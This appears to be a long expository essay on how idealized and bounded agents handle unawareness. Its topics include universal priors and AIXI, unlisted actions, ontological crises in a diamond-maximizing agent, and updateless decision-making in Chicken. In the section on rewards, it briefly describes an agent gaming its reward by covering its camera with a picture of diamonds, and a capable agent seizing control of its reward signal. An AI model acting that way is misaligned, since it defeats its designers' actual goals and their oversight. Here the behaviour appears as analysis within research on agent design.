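P(a kind seen m times) = (m − α) / (T + θ)

Suppose the naturalist has caught ten beetles of four kinds, five of them of the most common kind. With α = 1/2 and θ = 1, the next beetle has a 27% chance of being a new kind and a 41% chance of being the most common kind. If it is a new kind, the chance that the following beetle is another new kind rises to 29%. Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. Under that rule, the chance of a new kind is only 9% after ten beetles, and it falls with every catch.

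Schipper's agent forecasts novelty using ordinary expected utility on a single space. A universal prior can do nearly as well, because the agent's forecasting rule is a short program when α and θ have simple values. But a 27% chance of finding a new kind of beetle isn't enough for the naturalist to decide whether to bring a bigger net.

### Events that no contract can describe

Some events are hard to define even though everyone understands them. *Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) begins with the American judge Potter Stewart, who doubted that he could ever define hard-core pornography but wrote, "I know it when I see it". Another example is a university that can recognize a professor who deserves tenure but can't write down a complete rule for it in advance.

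In the earlier *Incomplete written contracts*, Anderlini and Felli (1994) required a contract to be an algorithm that computes what each party receives from a description of what happened. This requirement alone did not leave gaps, because such an algorithm can come as close as one likes to the ideal contract. Gaps appeared when they placed a similar restriction on how the parties choose a contract. The right program existed, but, much as with the generator's seed, it was difficult to find.

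The later paper looks for events that no finite description can even approximate. Suppose there is an endless list of cases, each with an endless list of yes-or-no features, and the probability of a set of cases is its long-run share of the list, so the even-numbered cases have a probability of 1/2. A coin toss for each case decides whether it belongs to an event Z. If a rule mentions finitely many features and covers a positive share of the list, almost certainly half of the cases it covers will belong to Z, so the rule is useless for predicting Z.

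Suppose two risk-averse people will each receive a dollar under opposite conditions, one if Z happens and the other if it doesn't. They would like to insure each other, but Z happens in half the cases covered by any clause they can write. Varying the payment from clause to clause would only add risk, so they do best to sign no contract. Because they still know the probability of Z and how it would affect them, Al-Najjar and colleagues distinguish such events from unforeseen contingencies.

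The example depends on an unusual kind of probability, in which each case has probability zero although the whole list has probability one. With ordinary probabilities, the first million or billion cases would have nearly all the probability, and a contract could list which of them belong to Z. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that this feature is unavoidable and that the possible states have to be a negligible part of the set of all bit sequences.

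So these events can't arise under a universal prior. Any event it assigns a probability can be approximated as closely as one likes by an event that depends on finitely many bits. This supports the completeness claim for an ideal agent, but an agent with limited memory may be unable to describe even an event that depends on few bits. Most events that depend only on the first 40 bits take about a trillion bits to describe, because the description has to list which of the 2^40 possible beginnings belong to the event.

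### Expecting a surprise

People often suspect that they have overlooked something. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), the principal, who might be a regulator, can doubt whether she has considered every kind of cost but can't know which kind she has missed. Her doubt doesn't affect her behaviour in the model because she has no way to act on it.

*Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke 2026) assumes that agents know only what is true and that knowing an event implies knowing any larger event that contains it. Necessitation may fail, meaning that the agent may not know Ω, the event that contains all others, and ¬K(Ω) represents whatever the agent is missing. If the agent knew ¬K(Ω), then ¬K(Ω) would be true by the first assumption. But the agent would also know Ω by the second, so K(Ω) would be true as well, which is a contradiction. K¬K(Ω) is therefore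 empty, so the agent never knows that it is missing something. Learning about a new event shows the agent that it used to be missing something but not whether it still is.

Rathke's proof shows that agents can't know that they are missing something. It doesn't support Rathke's broader conclusion that agents can never know whether they know everything. If K(Ω) is Ω, then K(K(Ω)) is Ω too, and the agent knows that it is missing nothing. An agent with a universal prior is in this position. It would be just as certain of this if aliens sold a box that solves the halting problem, a hypothesis it can give no weight.

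To let such doubts influence decisions, Karni and Vierø (2016) derive from an agent's choices both a probability of discovering an unknown consequence and a utility for it, even though the consequence may not exist. *Unintended Consequences*, which Vierø wrote with Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont in 2026, applies a similar idea to cause and effect. Each action a has a probability s(a) of leading to something that none of the agent's models can explain, and v is the agent's guess at what such a surprise would be worth. The value of the action is

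s(a) · v + (1 − s(a)) · (its expected value under the models the agent has)

The paper's main example is a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a value of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. It doesn't occur to him that people might breed cobras for the money, and the actual value is −5.

Suppose the governor had thought there was a 20% chance that the bounty would surprise him and no chance of a surprise without it (invented figures, and later periods are left out). If he valued a surprise at −5, the bounty would be worth 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.8, and he would still offer it. If he valued a surprise at −10, the bounty would be worth −2.8, and he would do nothing. He could reach either decision without ever thinking of cobra farms. (Thinking of new actions, as opposed to new consequences, requires other models.)

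An agent that gives positive probability to every possible model does not need this formula, because it never sees anything that all its models rule out. An ideal agent with a universal prior gives positive probability to every finite string of bits, so it would set s(a) to zero for every action. A bounded agent would be reckless to do the same. It could estimate s(a) from how often its models have failed before, much as the naturalist estimates the chance of a new beetle. Choosing v is much harder. The governor could have looked up how badly earlier surprises turned out, but he would have had no particular reason to expect the next one to be similar.

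## A control the agent does not know it has

The governor who paid for dead cobras overlooked something other people could do. An agent can also overlook something it could do itself.

Imagine a robot in a closed room. At each step, its program sends one of nine signals, which turn its wheels or move its arm. The robot also contains a radio transmitter, and a tenth signal would make the transmitter open the door. The robot has never sent that signal. It predicts that the door will stay shut, and it is right every time. After enough experience, it may correctly predict everything it observes in that room and still never get out. Whether a universal prior can help depends on whether the tenth signal is on the robot's list of possible actions.

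### The lists that come before the prior

AIXI's hypotheses are environments. After a history h and an action a, an environment ν gives each possible percept e (an observation together with a reward) a probability ν(e | h, a), and the agent predicts with the mixture:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

The sum runs over environments but not over lists of actions or percepts. Meulemans and colleagues fix finite sets of actions, observations and rewards before they define any environment, and Leike and Hutter also assume finite sets. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a review of the theory behind AIXI, any finite sets will do, so the designer chooses them. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a program that demonstrates such agents, the environment supplies both lists, and the agent can always choose from the full list of actions.

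Suppose the tenth signal is on the list. The class then contains environments in which the signal opens the door, others in which it does nothing, and others in which it works only after the robot has turned around three times. The prior covers every computable consequence of every listed action, so the robot is aware of the signal but uncertain about what it does. It may still never send the signal, just as the dogmatist in the warehouse never put an object on the right.

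If the list has only nine signals, every environment takes strings of those nine as its input, so none specifies what the tenth would do. The class may well include environments with a radio-controlled door, and the robot could even become confident that a radio signal would open it. But the sum has no term for "the door will open if I send the tenth signal", not even one with a weight of zero.

An unlisted control can be a side effect of the agent's own computation. Suppose the robot's processor heats up during long calculations, and a heat sensor opens the door. A bounded agent could learn that the door tends to open after hard problems. But "think harder" is not on its list of actions, so it would treat the door as outside its control, much as it treats the weather, unless one of the nine signals led to hard problems. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues designed in 2025 predict their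 own actions as well as their percepts, but those actions also come from a fixed set.

### Complex actions as strings of signals

A defender of the completeness claim can reply that complex actions are sequences of elementary ones. A robot pianist doesn't need "play a sonata" on its list of actions if the list contains every movement of every finger. If the designer lists every signal the hardware can send, an ideal agent has already considered everything it could do by sending signals.

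This is true of AIXI. To choose an action, it alternates between maximizing over its possible actions and averaging over the percepts that might follow, for each step until the end of its lifetime. In effect, it ranks every policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far.

A bounded agent can't consider every sequence of signals it could send. With ten elementary signals and 50 steps, there are 10^50 sequences. If only one opens the door, a machine that considered 10^18 a second would need about 3 × 10^24 years to go through them all. There are far more policies than sequences, because a policy can respond to observations. If one of two observations follows each signal, a policy has to specify a signal for each of 2^50 − 1 situations. The number of policies then has about a quadrillion digits.

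Some sequences are much easier to find than these figures suggest. If the door clicks after each correct signal, the robot can work out the sequence one signal at a time, in at most 500 tries. The sequence "signal 7, fifty times" has a short program, so an agent that searched policies in order of description length would reach it early. But a random sequence of 50 signals takes about 166 bits to describe, and finding it is like finding a generator's seed.

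An agent also often thinks about its options in terms other than strings. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives the example of a mathematician looking for a proof. Every proof technique can in principle be described in English, so the mathematician is choosing among English texts, but mathematicians don't usually think of their work that way. Similarly, a new player of a video game may consider only the arrow keys when the game also responds to eye movements in front of a webcam. The useful action is somewhere among the strings, as the defender says, but a bounded agent has to think of it before it can compare it with anything else.

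### The chance of discovering an action

Halpern and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and earns rewards that depend on its actions. They add an action, "explore", which may reveal another action the agent was unaware of. The agent can perform only the actions it has discovered. It also has to realize that there may be something to discover, or it would have no reason to explore.

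Let D(t) be the chance that the agent's t-th exploration succeeds if one action is still undiscovered and all earlier explorations have failed. This chance depends on the kind of search. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each failure rules out a place. It stays constant for someone who tries things at random, and it may fall for someone looking for a proof. The probability that T explorations all fail is

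(1 − D(1)) · (1 − D(2)) · … · (1 − D(T)) ≤ e^−(D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T))

because 1 − x is never more than e^−x. If the sum of the chances grows without limit, the probability of failure shrinks to zero. Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn to earn nearly the best possible average reward. If the sum stays finite and no single exploration is certain to succeed, there is a lasting chance that the agent never finds the action, and no algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal results.

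| Chance of success on try t | Chance of failure after T tries | Tries needed for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)) | No number is enough |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(T + 1) | 99 |
| 10^-50 | (1 − 10^-50)^T | About 4.6 × 10^50 |

The first row is an example from the paper. The agent knows that it is missing exactly one action and what that action is worth, but it still has a one-half chance of never finding the action.

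The last row describes a robot that tries sequences of 50 signals at random. It satisfies the condition because a constant chance adds up to infinity over endless tries. The theorem also implies that the robot can learn in polynomial time, since the theorem treats 10^-50 as a constant. So the condition separates the cases where learning is possible from those where it isn't, but many of the possible cases are hopeless in practice. The agent also needs to know D in advance to decide when to stop exploring, and it is unclear where it would get that knowledge.

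In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) tried the approach on a simulated humanoid robot that had to learn to walk. They let six joints take three positions each and defined an action as a sequence of four postures lasting about half a second. This gives (3^6)^4, or about 282 billion, possible actions. Performing them all in real time would take more than 4,000 years. But many actions moved the robot without making it fall, and random testing found 89 of them in 24 hours. The robot learned several ways of walking, the best of which was backwards. In another run, with hints from a human expert and a finer choice of ankle positions, it found 180 useful actions. With bad hints, it did worse than with random testing.

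Rong and colleagues count a robot as aware of an action only if it has identified the action as potentially useful, either because someone programmed the action in or because the robot has simulated it. A robot that has only ever walked is unaware of running, even though it can send every command that running requires. On this definition, listing the elementary signals makes a bounded agent aware of very few of the actions it could perform with them.

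### Learning of an action from an expert

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farmer whose barley comes out deformed after several good harvests. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and recommends fungicide. The farmer had not heard of the fungus or the fungicide, and would probably not have discovered them by planting more barley.

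They tested this kind of learning on ten randomly generated problems. Each had seven yes-or-no actions, seven conditions that held before the agent acted, and seven outcomes. The agent began with only one action and one outcome. It then received 3,000 pieces of evidence, either its own trials or messages from a simulated expert who knew the whole problem and always told the truth. When the agent had been choosing badly for a while, the expert could point out a better action, possibly one the agent had never heard of. Each message could introduce only one new term. If two trials looked identical but earned different rewards, the agent concluded that it was missing something and asked what else affected the reward.

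The baseline agent ignored all evidence that its original terms were inadequate. Innes and colleagues measured how much expected reward each agent's final policy lost compared with the best policy, with rewards ranging from 0 to 50. They reported results, averaged over 100 runs, for the problems on which their main agent did best and worst.

| Agent | Loss on the best problem | Loss on the worst problem |
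|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Main agent, which adds new terms | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Same, but resets its probabilities after each discovery | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows all 21 terms from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The baseline was easy to beat because it could never use an action it did not start with. The comparison with the third agent is more informative because it shows that what an agent learned before a discovery remains useful afterwards. Becoming aware late also hurt the main agent, which ended with a worse policy than the agent that knew every term from the start. On the best problem, the main agent's total reward over the whole run was less than 1% above the baseline's. Each message from the expert replaced a trial.

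The main agent preferred simple models, with few causal links. A version without this preference ran out of time or memory in 70% to 100% of its runs, depending on the problem. A simplicity prior was therefore very useful to a bounded agent because it kept the number of models manageable, but every new action came from the expert.

Innes and Lascarides (2019) extended the method to sequences of decisions in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*. They considered an alternative, similar to a universal prior, in which the agent starts with a model containing infinitely many hidden states. They objected that such models don't address what to do when an agent discovers a new action. The hidden states also don't correspond to concepts, so the agent couldn't ask an expert about them.

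Their own method guarantees only that the agent's loss eventually falls to a level the expert tolerates. In one test, a robot had to fetch coffee and started out knowing only how to move. With a tolerant expert, it never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because it did well enough that the expert stayed silent.

The 2018 paper assumes that agents cannot perform an action they are unaware of, but concedes that somebody might lean on a button without knowing it is there. The robot with the hot processor similarly opens the door using a control it does not know it has.

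### When nothing looks wrong

The farmer saw deformed barley, but the robot in the closed room has no such clue, because all its predictions come true. *Unintended Consequences* calls this a steady state. The agent does what seems best given its beliefs, observes only what those beliefs can explain, and so never revises them. In the paper's example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise without it, and keeps this belief because the sun always rises.

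The tribe knows it could stay in bed and is wrong only about what would happen if it did, whereas the robot doesn't know there is anything else to try. The paper's 2026 model also gives agents a fixed set of actions, so it explains how an agent can stay wrong about its options but not how it could discover a new one.

### New acts and new consequences

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models an agent whose list of acts can grow. The agent starts with finite lists of acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each act would have. If the robot knows two acts, "send signal 1" and "wait", and two consequences, "door shut" and "door open", there are 2^2 = 4 states.

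Suppose the robot learns of the tenth signal. It now has three acts and 2^3 = 8 states, because each old state splits into one where the tenth signal opens the door and one where it doesn't. This is orthogonal growth in de Canson's terms, like realizing that a book might be a paperback or a hardback.

Suppose instead that the robot learns of a new consequence, "an alarm goes off". It then has 3^2 = 9 states, four old and five new. In each new state, at least one act sets off the alarm. This is lateral growth, like hearing of short stories for the first time. Karni and Vierø also allow the agent to discover a link between a known act and a known consequence that it had thought unconnected. Some states that had zero probability then become possible, which cannot happen under Bayes's rule.

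Their rule for updating, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the relative probabilities of the old states. If the robot thought one old state was three times as probable as another, it still thinks so after learning of the alarm, though both probabilities may have fallen to make room for the new states. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2018) later allowed a new consequence to rule out some old states.

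When the tenth signal divides a state in two, the rule requires the probabilities of the parts to add up to the old probability, but it doesn't determine how large each one is. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, propose an extra assumption to narrow this down. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, object to keeping the old ratios, because a discovery can itself be informative. For example, a robot that finds a hidden transmitter in its body might reasonably suspect that the room is a test and that the door opens more easily than it had thought.

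A universal prior would settle how to divide each state, as it would for de Canson's refinements, but only if the tenth signal were on its list. Otherwise, the designer has to add the signal and define a new class of environments that accept ten signals.

New consequences cause less trouble for prediction. Suppose the robot's camera produces images of a million black or white pixels. The list of percepts contains all 2^1,000,000 possible images, including every view of an open door and of machines that nobody has invented yet. None of these images can be new to the prior. (A new sensor is different. If an engineer installs a thermometer, its readings are new symbols unless they reach the robot through a channel it already has.)

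But a consequence in Karni and Vierø's model is something the agent has preferences about, and the agent doesn't yet have preferences about images. Suppose the robot plans with two consequences, "battery full" and "battery empty". It might correctly predict every pixel its camera would show if the door opened and still not have "the way out is clear" in its list of outcomes. AIXI doesn't need such a list, because every percept includes a number measuring how good the result was. An agent that is supposed to care about the door itself needs a way to tell which images show an open door, and it needs to know how much it values the door being open.

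## An agent that values diamonds and learns about atoms

An agent has more trouble recognizing what it values when its whole model of the world changes. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given almost unlimited computing power. Diamond seems easy to define as a goal, since the agent only has to count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

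Suppose the agent's early model of the world contains gems with labels such as "ruby" and "diamond", and its utility function counts the gems labelled "diamond". The model has no atoms. After many observations, a program that simulates particles predicts the camera's images better than the old model does. This program has positions and forces but no gems or labels, so the utility function has nothing to count. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. (An ontology, in this sense, is the stock of things and states that a model contains.)

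### Why good predictions do not locate the diamond

The particle program gains weight when its output matches the bits from the camera, so we know what the output stands for. But neither the prior nor Bayes's rule assigns any meaning to the bits in the program's memory.

*Ontology identification*, an essay on the diamond problem, imagines a conveniently written program in which the number 6 stands for a carbon atom and is followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. A diamond counter would look for 6s followed by a list of exactly four 6s. But another program could make the same predictions while storing the same particles as waves or in compressed form. There, the counter would find nothing, or 6s that stand for something else.

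The essay considers allowing only programs written in the convenient form. Its example is AIXI-atomic, an agent whose hypotheses are all universes made of classical atoms. When this agent observes quantum effects, its simplest remaining explanation is a giant computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera records. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer and would not care about the carbon we would point to. It could still predict its observations well, because a computer made of classical atoms can produce any computable sequence of images.

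### Two programs with the same predictions

Imagine that the agent's camera watches a tray. When the agent pulls a lever, a diamond appears in the picture. Two programs predict this.

- The press program simulates a machine that squeezes graphite into diamond and drops it onto the tray.
- The screen program simulates a room with no such machine. A screen covers the camera's lens, and a computer calculates what the camera would have recorded if the press existed.

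Whatever the agent does, the two programs assign the same probability as each other to every image. Suppose the screen program is 100 bits longer because it has to describe the screen as well as the calculation. The odds then start at 2^100 to one in favour of the press program, and no observation changes them.

The programs do differ in ways that matter to the agent's goal. Suppose a second lever, out of the camera's view, makes a diamond if the screen program is right and does nothing if the press program is right, without ever changing the picture. An agent that wants diamonds should pull the first lever if it gives the press program a higher probability than the screen program, and the second lever otherwise. Its choice depends entirely on the prior odds, and so on the universal machine. Unlike the machine's influence on predictions, its influence on this choice never fades.

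The universal mixture treats the two programs as one hypothesis because they compute the same probabilities for observations. The shorter program determines that hypothesis's weight. In the coin-flip construction, each program contributes separately to the weight, but the agent's forecasts use only the total.

Searching the programs' memory for the right pattern would not be enough either. The screen program has to calculate what the diamond would look like, so it may well contain the same list of carbon atoms as the press program. A good test would have to distinguish a simulated diamond from a model of a diamond inside a simulated computer.

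### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s limits an agent's ability to identify the programs in which diamonds occur, even if it had enough time to inspect every program. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

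No procedure can always decide whether a program will at some point output a picture of a diamond. For any program q that only does arithmetic, we can write a new program that runs q without printing anything and then prints a picture of a diamond. The new program prints the picture if and only if q stops, so a procedure that could always decide this property would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

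An agent could still find every program that prints such a picture by running all programs in parallel and waiting. But it could not always tell whether a program that has printed no picture so far will print one later, so it would never have a complete list of the programs that never print one.

Rice's theorem applies less widely than people sometimes assume. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* stresses that the theorem is about the inputs a program accepts, not the steps the machine takes. For example, one can easily decide whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral.

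The press program and the screen program have the same outputs, but only one of them contains a diamond on the tray, so Rice's theorem does not cover the property of containing a diamond. The argument with q still works if the new program simulates a room with a diamond instead of printing a picture, so there is also no general procedure for deciding whether a program contains a diamond.

An agent can still succeed with particular programs. Anyone who understands the convenient program can find its diamonds, and can check the first million steps by running it. An agent could also restrict itself to programs that it knows how to read. A device that solves the halting problem could determine whether a program ever reaches a state that passes a given test for diamond, but somebody would still have to supply the test.

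### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc's method compares the new model with the old one and gives each new state the value of the old states it most resembles, without searching for diamonds. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. An action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities.

A map φ translates every new state s into a probability distribution over the old states t. If U is the old utility function, the new one is

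U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t)

To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map that translates old states into new ones. One can then predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back. With a good pair of maps, this prediction closely matches the new model's own, the same holds when the models swap roles, and the two models' observations agree. A search program adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

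In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The values below come from the best map found in ten runs of the search. The last column, which is not in the paper, applies the same map to an agent that wanted to stand in the old cell 2.

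| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants it, which seems correct. The other agent now values the middle cell half as much as its goal, which is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in its old goal required it.

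De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also has a weakness that doesn't show up in the corridor example, which is that it matches states only by how they respond to actions and what the agent observes in them. Suppose the old model has the states "diamond on tray" and "empty tray", and the new model has "screen shows diamond" and "screen shows empty tray". If the two models respond to the lever in the same way, the match is perfect, and the picture is assigned the full value of the diamond. De Blanc requires that models with the same structure map onto each other exactly. This is sensible when only the names have changed, but here it replaces the goal of having a diamond with the goal of having a picture of one.

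### Which concepts survive a change of model

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the problem is a family of problems that vary in difficulty. One group involves changes in how finely a model divides the world, as in the corridor.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, show when a concept is sure to survive. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them, such as the temperature of a gas. They take two agents who make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different latents. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

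- Once one knows the latent, neither set of observations provides any further information about the other.
- Either set alone is enough to work out the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's latent is natural, it can be calculated from any latent that the other agent uses to fully explain the connection between the two sets. If the first agent's latent isn't natural, this isn't guaranteed.

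Suppose every stone is either diamond or glass, and that a scratch test and a heat test each reveal which. If the results are otherwise unrelated, "diamond or glass" is a natural latent. A particle model that explains why the two tests agree must then contain the information needed to tell diamond from glass, although someone still has to find that information in the model. "Real diamond or perfect illusion" is not a natural latent, because neither test provides any information about it. So the theorem gives some hope that an agent can still identify diamonds after it learns about atoms, but no hope that it can tell a real diamond from a perfect illusion.

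Neural networks that learn hidden states from observations have a similar limit. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) considers networks whose learned states match the true ones except for a rotation or reflection. It proves that a plan based on the learned states is as good as one based on the true states if rotating or reflecting the states doesn't change the objective. Suppose the true state consists of two numbers, the amount of diamond and the amount of graphite, and the network has swapped them. An agent that wants to keep both amounts near zero will do as well as it would with the true state, but one that maximizes the first number to get diamond will make graphite instead.

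Some cases require a decision about values, such as whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. *Ontology identification* compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some but not all of the features of human brains. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first need to find them in its new model.

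Learning from examples doesn't avoid such decisions. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* points out that two situations can agree on every labelled example and still require different answers in a new case. If all the examples are ordinary diamonds and pieces of glass, they don't settle whether carbon-14 counts.

### Rewards instead of diamonds

A defender of the universal prior can reply that an agent needs no map if its utility depends only on what it observes. AIXI's percepts include rewards, and its list of possible percepts doesn't change when it learns about atoms. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI's prior covers both reward functions and environments, so it can learn what earns rewards in the same way it learns everything else.

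This reply works, but it changes the goal. If the diamond agent earns a reward for each diamond its camera sees, covering the lens with a picture of diamonds may be easier than making any. Soares (2015) argues in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that no reward based on observations fully avoids this, because the agent achieves the intended goal only when that is the easiest way to get the reward. Having people hand out the rewards makes cheating harder, but a capable agent might eventually take control of the reward signal. De Blanc likewise rejects the approach because the builders care about the world, and the reward is only a proxy for it.

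Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, widen AIXI's choice of goals considerably, letting it maximize any continuous utility function of the whole history of actions and percepts. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough beginning of the history nearly determines its utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at time t, it always does better by waiting one more step.

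The ignorance in Wyeth and Hutter's title arises because some programs in the universal class stop printing, which leaves some probability unassigned. Suppose that after some action the mixture gives probability 0.6 to a history with utility 1 and 0.3 to a history with utility 0.2, leaving 0.1 unassigned. If the missing 0.1 is treated as the chance that the agent dies, and death has utility 0, the action is worth 0.6 + 0.06 = 0.66. Another option is to treat it as ignorance about which history will follow and assume the worst. If the worst possible history has utility 0.2, this adds 0.02 and the action is worth 0.68. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for equating the missing probability with death, and they show that the pessimistic rule is in some respects easier to compute.

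Neither rule helps with the tray. The press program and the screen program never stop printing and produce the same histories, so every utility function defined on histories assigns them the same value. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth doubts that a safe and useful utility function is easy to write down and says the paper does not address that problem directly.

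One could instead define utility on the programs themselves. A comment on *Save the princess* describes a proposal in which the utility function covers every computable ontology in advance, so the agent already knows what to value whichever one is correct. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* likewise defines utility over encodings of all possible realities and takes expectations with Solomonoff's prior. Such an agent would have no ontological crisis. But the problem of unawareness would shift to its designers, who would have to settle what counts as diamond in every program, including programs based on physics that nobody has thought of.

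### When prediction is complete

A difference that no observation could reveal can still matter to an agent that cares about more than what it will observe. People often care in this way. Parents want their child to be safe, and would not settle for reassuring messages from a perfect forger. The agent with two levers also has to act differently depending on whether the diamonds are real. A defender could still say that such a difference is not real, and that an agent with perfect forecasts is aware of everything. This is reasonable for an agent that wants only rewards, because the difference would never affect what it does.

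A person who has thought of both the press and the screen can be in doubt about which is right, but an agent that assigns probabilities only to sequences of observations can't. The same sequences occur whether or not the diamonds are real, so no set of sequences corresponds to "the diamonds are real", and the agent assigns that event no probability, not even zero. In economists' terms, its state space can't express the event. This seems to be unawareness in the full sense, and it affects even an ideal agent in a computable world, where Putnam's argument did not refute the completeness claim.

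The difference between diamond and glass is a milder case. Some sequences of test results correspond to "this stone is diamond", so the event has a probability, but the agent may not know which sequences they are. On de Canson's refinement view, the agent's awareness would grow if a programmer pointed them out. It could then start collecting diamonds, although its forecasts of every test would not change.

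## A game of Chicken with an unforeseen kind of opponent

Some agents have to commit to a plan before they have thought of everything that matters to it. In the game of Chicken, two players drive towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight) or swerve. If one visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other had better swerve. Each player therefore has a reason to commit first and to spend little time thinking beforehand.

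Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an agent should do if a new possibility occurs to it after it has made a commitment. They worry that early AI systems might rush into such commitments. In their version of Chicken, the opponent moves first and Alice sees that move before choosing her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. The opponent perfectly predicts how Alice would respond to each move and picks the one that is better for itself.

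Once the opponent has dared, Alice loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if she dares. If she decides at that point, she will swerve, and the opponent, foreseeing this, will dare. If she would dare even then, the opponent foresees a crash and swerves, and Alice gets 0. So she does best with a fixed policy that she would follow even when doing so lowers her payoff.

An updateless agent has such a policy without making any promises. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes it as choosing the mapping from observations to actions that does best across all possible histories of the world, weighted by its prior. It doesn't change these weights in response to what it observes.

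### Opponents who always dare

Now suppose that some opponents are "crazy", meaning that they dare no matter what Alice's policy is. They could still be rational, since they might enjoy crashes or, in a more realistic kind of bargaining, might have committed themselves to an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered.

Let p be the prior probability that the opponent is crazy. Alice will dare if the opponent swerves, so she only has to decide what to do after a dare.

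- If her policy is to dare, a normal opponent swerves and she gets 0, but a crazy one crashes into her. The policy is worth −10p.
- If her policy is to swerve, both kinds of opponent dare, and the policy is worth −1.

She should therefore swerve if p is greater than 1/10. Daring is worth −0.5 when p is 5%, which is better than swerving, and −2 when p is 20%, which is worse.

In the 5% case, when Alice sees her opponent dare, she can be sure the opponent is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. She dares anyway and crashes, because she still rates her policy by the prior, under which its effect on normal opponents outweighs the crash.

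### Thinking of the crazy type too late

Suppose instead that Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She adopts the policy of always daring and expects it to earn her 0. Then the opponent dares, which she had considered impossible, and it occurs to her that some opponents may dare regardless. (As Macé and colleagues note, she might also suspect that her senses have deceived her.)

If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the new idea, keeps to her plan and crashes. But she can't always be closed-minded. If she discovers a rule of the game that forbids the action she had planned, she can no longer follow her plan.

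If Alice is open-minded, she works out what prior she should have had if she had known of all the possibilities she knows of now. She then follows the policy that is best under this prior, among those that fit what she has already done. She doesn't update on the dare, so she uses the probability she should have given to crazy opponents before the game, not the probability that she is facing one now. If that probability is 20%, she swerves, but if it is 5%, she dares and crashes, as she would if she were closed-minded.

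The result then depends on a probability that Alice has to choose after the fact. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help her, because she had only one hypothesis about her opponent and so no ratio of probabilities to preserve. Macé and colleagues don't settle how she should choose. Treating both types as equally likely would give 1/2, but they offer this only as an unrealistic illustration. They think it slightly more realistic for Alice to consider how evolution might have shaped her opponents. They also mention giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, and say that such general rules will often be computationally intractable but may be a useful starting point.

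### Opponents who exploit a new idea

Opponents can exploit an open-minded agent. Suppose Alice would settle on a 20% probability that her opponent is crazy if she thought of the possibility. A normal opponent can foresee that daring will make her think of it and swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded agent would have got.

Macé and colleagues consider a version of open-mindedness that refuses to change policy when that would allow this sort of exploitation. It protects Alice from normal opponents, but she crashes into crazy ones, and her policy has an expected value of −2 instead of −1 under her revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer the version that opponents can exploit.

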